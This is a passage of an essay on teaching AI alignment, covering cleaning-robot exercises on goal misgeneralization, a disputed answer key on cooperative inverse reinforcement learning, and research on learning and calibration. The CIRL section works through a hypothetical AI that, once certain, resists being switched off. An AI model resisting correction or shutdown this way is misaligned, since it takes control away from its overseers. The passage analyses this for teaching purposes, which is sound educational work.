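Some details of the case keep these answers unambiguous. Without the log, readers couldn't rule out that the robot is unable to see rice on grey tiles, and the best answer to the original case would be "it depends". If the walls were blue, the robot might be trying to polish them. The training home also needs its clean blue section. If every blue section had been dirty, both rewards would have given the same points in training and produced the same robot. That version would suit a discussion rather than a quiz, because the shine case would then also be goal misgeneralization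 by Shah and Krakovna's question about incorrect training data, even though the company had written the wrong reward.

A note with the answers should also explain that they don't show whether the robot is inner misaligned in the stricter sense, because the case doesn't describe how the robot works internally.

Readers who get all three right can continue with a game by the researcher Nate Soares, which a commenter quotes under *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*. One player names a wrong rule that the AI might have learned, and the other names a training situation that would have penalised it. The first player wins if the other has to invent strange and unlikely training data, and loses if the only rules left are unnatural. For example, if the first player names the rule "polish blue floors", the second can answer with a training home that has mess on grey tiles. The first player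 might then suggest "clean up mess, but only in homes that have a blue floor somewhere". That second rule already sounds unnatural, though with a real system the players may disagree about which rules are unnatural.

### When the answer key may be wrong

The robot story is invented, so its writer can add facts until one answer is clearly best. Questions about real proposals are harder to settle. Ngo's list asks readers to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't solve the alignment problem. In CIRL, an AI doesn't know what a person wants and tries to work it out while the two act together. One reader followed Ngo's link to an answer and couldn't see how it related to any reason to expect such an AI to kill people.

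The linked answer concerned a problem called fully updated deference, which a small example makes clearer. Suppose an AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is and will switch the AI off if the action is bad, which is worth 0. The AI can act at once or wait for the person to decide:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

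wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the AI waits. But once it has learned enough to be certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If the person then reaches for the switch, the AI will think the person is making a mistake. This does no harm if the AI is right. But if its starting assumptions left out what the person really wants, it can be certain and wrong, and it will no longer accept correction. One can therefore argue that the starting assumptions are the real problem and that the AI's refusal to defer is only a consequence of them.

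The reader who complained answered instead that CIRL is unlikely to work for an AI far more capable than people, because people can teach an AI only what they can demonstrate or explain. A reply in *Is CIRL a promising agenda* gives another answer, that CIRL needs a good model of how people's preferences relate to what an AI can observe, and nobody has one. Its writer also says that an AI can be good without deferring to people, and so would presumably reject the linked answer.

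The answer key would be fairer if it accepted any answer that names something CIRL needs and explains what goes wrong without it. Accepting only the linked answer would fail people who know the subject well. The wording "Explain why it doesn't" also gives away the verdict. The version in Ngo's course asks whether CIRL helps with a particular problem, and why or why not, so readers have to reach a verdict themselves.

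Course materials can also present a disputed claim as settled. *The Iliad Intensive course materials* (2026) provide mathematical exercises with solutions for people with strong technical backgrounds. One passage describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could keep swapping these options with the agent and take a little money each time. The passage concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent. A commenter who had written a post against this claim objected to the passage, and considered the controversy mostly resolved in the post's favour. The example does show what is wrong with circular preferences. But an agent might have no preference between some options without considering them equally good, and the example doesn't show that this agent would lose money. The example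 alone therefore doesn't give students enough reason to accept the passage's conclusion.

Some errors are just slips. BlueDot's *Unit 3* first defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour and inner misalignment by what a system has learned internally, but swaps the definitions further down the page. A student who learned the later definitions would lose marks on a quiz based on the earlier ones.

Ngo warned that he hadn't tried to solve all of his exercises and that the star ratings might be well off. Some of the exercises are open research questions. This does little harm when people use them for practice, and Ngo asked readers to send in answers and say which exercises were useful. But unsolved exercises are unsuitable for testing whether a reader is overconfident, because the reader could mispredict their score due to an inaccurate rating. A teacher could ask three or four researchers to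 answer each question separately, keep the questions on which they agree for tests, and use the others for discussion. *We started Lens Academy* (2026) describes a course that keeps its list of learning outcomes separate from its readings, so experts can review the list on its own. This separation would make such checks easier.

### Exercises that fix a frame in place

An exercise can have a correct answer key and still teach people to see a problem in only one way. A commenter on Ngo's list thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might have done more harm than good because it introduced so many ready-made distinctions, such as that between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The commenter then found these distinctions hard to set aside. Another reader worried about absorbing words like "objective" and "reward" before forming any ideas of their own, but found that working without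 them was slow and brought little feedback.

The game of breaking plans has a related problem. A commenter on Demski's post gave the example of a plan to reward an AI for approaching diamonds. A player objects that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead. Everyone concludes that simple reward training can't work and moves on to increasingly strange plans, though nobody has established that the objection is true. The commenter would rather ask which details of the training would make it true or false, and suggested that thought experiments could narrow this down. Demski replied that the player defending the plan can make exactly that argument, and suspected that the problem was how people play the game, not the game itself. But beginners may not know that they can answer an objection this way, so it would help to require them to say what would defeat each objection, as Hebbar's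 applicants had to.

The cleaning-robot set could do the same kind of harm. After ten such items, a reader may try to sort every failure into one of the three types. A teacher can guard against this by ending with a case that fits none of them well. Suppose two people share a home and both rate the robot's work. One wants the mess gone, the other wants shiny blue floors, and the robot learns to polish blue floors. The question "Was the training feedback wrong?" works only if the robot has one person to please, and here the feedback matched one person's wishes but not the other's. Readers could then try to write a better question.

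## What the evidence says about the remedies

Exercises such as the cleaning-robot set could help readers judge more new cases correctly or predict more accurately how many they will get right. Suppose a reader predicts 8 out of 10 and scores 5. If an exercise raises the score to 7 and the prediction to 10, the reader has learned something but is still overconfident by 3. If a warning lowers the prediction to 5 and leaves the score alone, the reader is perfectly calibrated but knows no more about alignment than before. Even lowering confidence isn't easy, since the animation about the easiness effect didn't measurably lower viewers' confidence.

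### A better class that felt worse

Most studies of teaching measure only what students learned, but Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, also asked students how much they felt they had learned. In the twelfth week of an introductory physics course at Harvard, they randomly divided the students between two rooms. In one room, small groups attempted each problem for about five minutes, and then the instructor explained the solution for another five. In the other, the instructor explained the same solution for the full ten minutes, as smoothly as possible (the timings are from Deslauriers, 2020, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*). Both rooms used the same slides and handouts. At the next class, the topic changed from static equilibrium to fluids and the rooms swapped methods, so every student had one class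 of each kind. A second run the following semester brought the total to 149 students.

After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". They then took a test, which had 12 multiple-choice questions according to the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*. A colleague who hadn't seen the slides wrote the questions from a list of learning objectives, and neither instructor saw the test beforehand. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about 68% of the lecture students and gave a lower rating than about 71% of them.

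The likely cause is processing fluency. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who thought the instructor was effective felt they had learned more, and that the type of class made no further difference to that feeling. "The instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion, which weakens this evidence. In further interviews, though, students said they took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth.

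The students' ratings put the two classes in the wrong order, but we can't tell which group was better calibrated because nobody predicted a score. The lecture students may have been overconfident, or the others may have been too modest. The result also isn't evidence against explanations, since the instructor spent about half of the active class explaining, after the students had tried each problem.

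*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (Park, Harlow and colleagues, 2021) found a similar difference in ratings among 4,257 students in 25 science, technology and mathematics classes. After adjustment for differences between the classes, 77% of students in lecture classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in active classes. Students in active classes rated the way their instructors ran group work more highly, and without that difference the gap would have been about 11.6 percentage points instead of 9.5. The survey didn't compare students' ratings with test results, so we can't tell whether they were wrong about how much they had learned.

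Anyone who chooses an explainer or a course by its ratings will therefore probably get the more polished one, whether or not it teaches more. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that people on BlueDot's alignment course rated the core videos 4.5 out of 5 on average and core resources in general about 4.3. The videos may well have been better, but we can't tell from these ratings, because smooth videos would probably get high marks either way. The very low ratings were more informative, since they came about equally from people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard, which at least helps a reader find something at the right level.

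Ratings are a better guide when the aim is to interest people. McCarty, who now teaches physics mostly through problems, still lectures a lot in a course meant to inspire. McCarty told The Hechinger Report (*College students often don't know when they're learning*) that watching Roger Federer can get you excited about tennis but won't make you a great player.

### Worked problems and self-explanation

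Researchers have tested several more specific remedies, but not on readers of alignment explainers. The effects below are in standard deviations, and many come from school or university subjects where the answers are much less disputed than in alignment.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) found that studying worked problems improved mathematics performance, with an average effect size of 0.48 across 55 studies. That average isn't limited to new kinds of problem, so it is only indirect evidence of transfer. Correct solutions worked better alone than when mixed with incorrect ones. But *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that learners gained more from incorrect solutions when they read an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves.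 An alignment exercise that shows a tempting wrong label should therefore include the reason it is wrong.

Support that helps novices can hinder them as they improve, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes Tetzlaff and colleagues' meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Novices did about half a standard deviation better with a lot of support, while advanced learners did better with little. So a reader who can already classify the robot's failures should stop studying solutions and start inventing cases. But this may not hold for every alignment skill. Judging whether a research proposal would work is more like diagnosis than algebra, and *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* notes that advanced learners in law and clinical diagnosis still seem to benefit from worked examples, possibly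 because these skills take longer to acquire.

Self-explanation means explaining material to yourself as you study it. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks down the results of a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues:

| What learners were doing, or what the prompt asked for | Effect |
|---|---|
| Studying a text | 0.79 |
| Solving problems | 0.48 |
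| Studying worked problems | 0.36 |
| Prompts to explain | 0.68 |
| Prompts to justify | 0.42 |
| Prompts about the learner's own thinking | 0.19 (three studies, not significant) |

These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain some of the results. They suggest that self-explanation helps people reading an explainer more than people studying a worked problem, which already contains an explanation. Barbieri and colleagues even found that worked problems helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain.

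The form of the explanation may matter too. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided 92 people learning calculus into three groups. One didn't explain anything, one chose explanations from a menu, and one wrote explanations and got feedback from a language model. All three groups learned, but writing with feedback led to better explanations on transfer problems. Readers of alignment explainers need a similar ability, because a correct label is of little use if the reason behind it is bad.

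### Recalling and comparing

Retrieval practice means trying to remember something instead of rereading it. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis by Pan and Rickard that found an effect on transfer of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.31 to 0.50. The effect varied a lot. Practice carried over well to questions that asked people to apply or infer something, and poorly to material they had read but not practised. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* points out that practice in one subject is very unlikely to help with an unrelated one.

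Recall practice sometimes doesn't transfer at all. In *Language-switching and retrieval-based learning*, 117 people answered yes-or-no questions about concepts they had either practised recalling or reread. They got 6.6 out of 10 right on the concepts they had recalled and 6.9 on those they had reread, where guessing would give 5. Matuschak, who wrote the alignment flashcards, worries in an April 2024 note, *Retrieval practice and transfer learning*, that the knowledge reinforced by memory prompts inside a text is "pretty brittle" and "doesn't transfer very well". This is an impression from a few years of observation, not a measurement, but a flashcard designer has no obvious reason to understate how well flashcards work.

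Whether it is better to answer questions or study worked examples depends on what the learner already knows. Nebel, in *Retrieval Practice vs. Worked Examples*, describes two experiments by Cao and Carvalho (2026), who invented an alien language and an alien arithmetic so that nobody would already know the material. When people learned the rules first, answering questions prepared them better for new items than studying worked examples did. When they had to work out the rules themselves, worked examples were better, but only if the questions kept repeating the same item. Answering questions also took longer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time. Someone who has just finished an explainer is more like the people who learned the rules first, and should probably go straight to questions, with a new case each time.

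Contrasting cases, such as the robot rewarded for removing mess and the robot rewarded for shine, address a different difficulty. People often fail to notice that a solution they know fits a new situation, as Gick and Holyoak showed in a 1980 study summarised in *Generation Effect*, a university teaching page from UMPI. Seeing what stays the same across two cases might help them notice. Matuschak also describes a 1994 geometry experiment by Paas and Van Merriënboer, in which more varied problems improved transfer when students studied worked solutions but not when they had to solve the problems themselves. That is consistent with giving beginners both robot cases with full answers before asking them to classify a third. But the experiment tested variety rather than contrast, so it doesn't show that changing exactly one fact, as the robot set does, works better than changing several.

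### Calibration is harder to improve

Those results all concern what people can do. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) tested whether feedback makes people's expectations of what they can do more accurate, and its results are discouraging. (JOLs are judgments of learning.) People expected to remember large print better, and they expected their memory to stay about the same over time or with more study. Feedback on memory performance cured neither illusion. Adding feedback on the judgments themselves partly corrected the second illusion in one experiment but not in the next. The illusion about large print shrank over repeated rounds, with or without feedback, when people also had a more reliable cue to judge by.

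Trying to recall an idea could give readers of explainers a more reliable cue to how well they understand it. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that asking people to judge their learning mostly didn't improve their comprehension of a text beyond reading it. When people had to recall the material before judging, comprehension improved a lot. Apparently, people don't check what they can remember before judging how well they know it unless they are asked to. A box at the end of a video asking "how well did you understand this?" will therefore probably achieve little, while "write down how training could produce the wrong goal, then predict your score" has a better chance of helping. The large gain was in comprehension, but it is reasonable to guess that predictions would improve too, because people rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain how it works.

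### Arguing with an AI that is often wrong

People who read alone could explain what they've read to an AI. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tested this with 165 physics students and analysed the results of 141. Everyone took a test of common misconceptions about force and motion, saw which questions they had got wrong and explained their reasoning. Half then discussed those questions with GPT-4o, in three rounds per question, while the others discussed the history of physics with it. The researchers had told everyone to treat the AI as a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of questions wrong.

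| Average score | Discussed physics history | Discussed their own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| After | 62.7% | 73.2% |

The 10.5-point difference at the end is large for at most 40 minutes of conversation. But the comparison group spent that time on something irrelevant, so we don't know whether the AI worked better than a good page of explanation would have. Both groups explained their reasoning, so that can't account for the difference.

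On its own, GPT-4o answered only 59% of the first test's questions correctly, even with written descriptions of the pictures. Its instructions for the dialogues included the correct answer, but six physics graduate students who graded all 822 dialogues still found at least one definitely false statement in nearly 20%. GPT-4o explained the key concept inaccurately in 11%. Students rated 91% of the dialogues helpful, so at least a tenth of all dialogues contained a false statement and still earned a good rating.

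Students did about equally well on the matching question afterwards whether the AI had explained the key concept clearly, wrongly or not at all. Weijers and colleagues take this as early evidence that thinking the problem through matters more than the AI's accuracy. They may be right, but the AI got the concept wrong in only about 90 dialogues, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and the good and bad explanations weren't randomly assigned. The wrong physics video also nearly doubled its viewers' misconceptions, which is a reason to be careful about concluding that accuracy matters less. Perhaps the warning, or knowing the right answer, helped the students who used the AI.

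The students took only one test, immediately afterwards, and didn't predict their scores. So the experiment supports using AI peers to improve understanding, at least in the short term, but doesn't show whether they help students judge how well they understand. Newer models would make fewer mistakes (OpenAI's o3 scored 83% on the same test), but a more accurate and fluent partner could also make students overconfident. An AI peer for teaching alignment would also need somebody to give it the right answers, and researchers disagree about some of them.

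### What alignment courses have counted

BlueDot published Adam Jones's unusually frank reviews of its March and June 2024 alignment courses. The June figures come from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024).

| Course | Attended the last taught session | Submitted a project | Submissions judged high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% | 17% | Not given |
| March 2024 | 74% (71% in the later review) | 36% | 42% |
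| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% |

About 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project in June, compared with 15% in March. Finishing a project takes more than recognising terms, so of these measures it is the closest to evidence of understanding. But it doesn't show that participants understood inner misalignment, because they chose their own topics and a good project on one technique needn't involve it. Part of the rise in quality could also come from a change in marking, since BlueDot began hiring judges more formally in June, having previously relied on staff, facilitators and contacts. Half the participants submitted nothing, which may mean that they were confused or only that they were busy.

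Jones acknowledged using proxies, which for the taught part of the course were attendance and "greater subjective understanding" of the learning objectives. Given the Harvard result, subjective understanding is a risky target, because a change that made participants work harder could teach them more but lower their ratings of their own understanding. BlueDot added comprehension exercises in June, but participants graded their own answers. Jones thought participants picked up knowledge "very well", citing interviews in which most could recall the gist of the main techniques. In the same interviews, few could say how people's ratings get into a model. Jones judged the course okay but not excellent at developing critical thinking and the other intended skills.

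Some of BlueDot's activities resemble the remedies that work. In one, each participant researched a topic, explained it to someone else and then discussed it with the group. In March this was among participants' favourite activities, so harder work needn't be unpopular. Nobody measured whether it improved their answers to new cases.

MIT AI Alignment's summer 2026 reading group takes much less time, because its small sections do all their work in the weekly meetings. BlueDot's participants had readings and exercises to do before each session, followed by a project of about 20 hours. Having no homework means that nobody can fall behind or skim the reading the night before. But any practice has to fit into the meetings, where inner alignment is one of many topics. A facilitator could still use the gap between meetings by opening each one with a new case about the previous week's idea, before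 anyone has looked at their notes.

Attendance also means different things in the two courses. The MIT course takes place mostly in its meetings, while someone could attend every BlueDot session without doing the reading. Higher attendance at one therefore wouldn't show that its participants understood more. Giving both groups the same test wouldn't settle which format teaches better either, because different people sign up for each. A fairer experiment would give a random half of the MIT sections one short problem to solve between meetings, then compare everyone's predictions and scores at the end.
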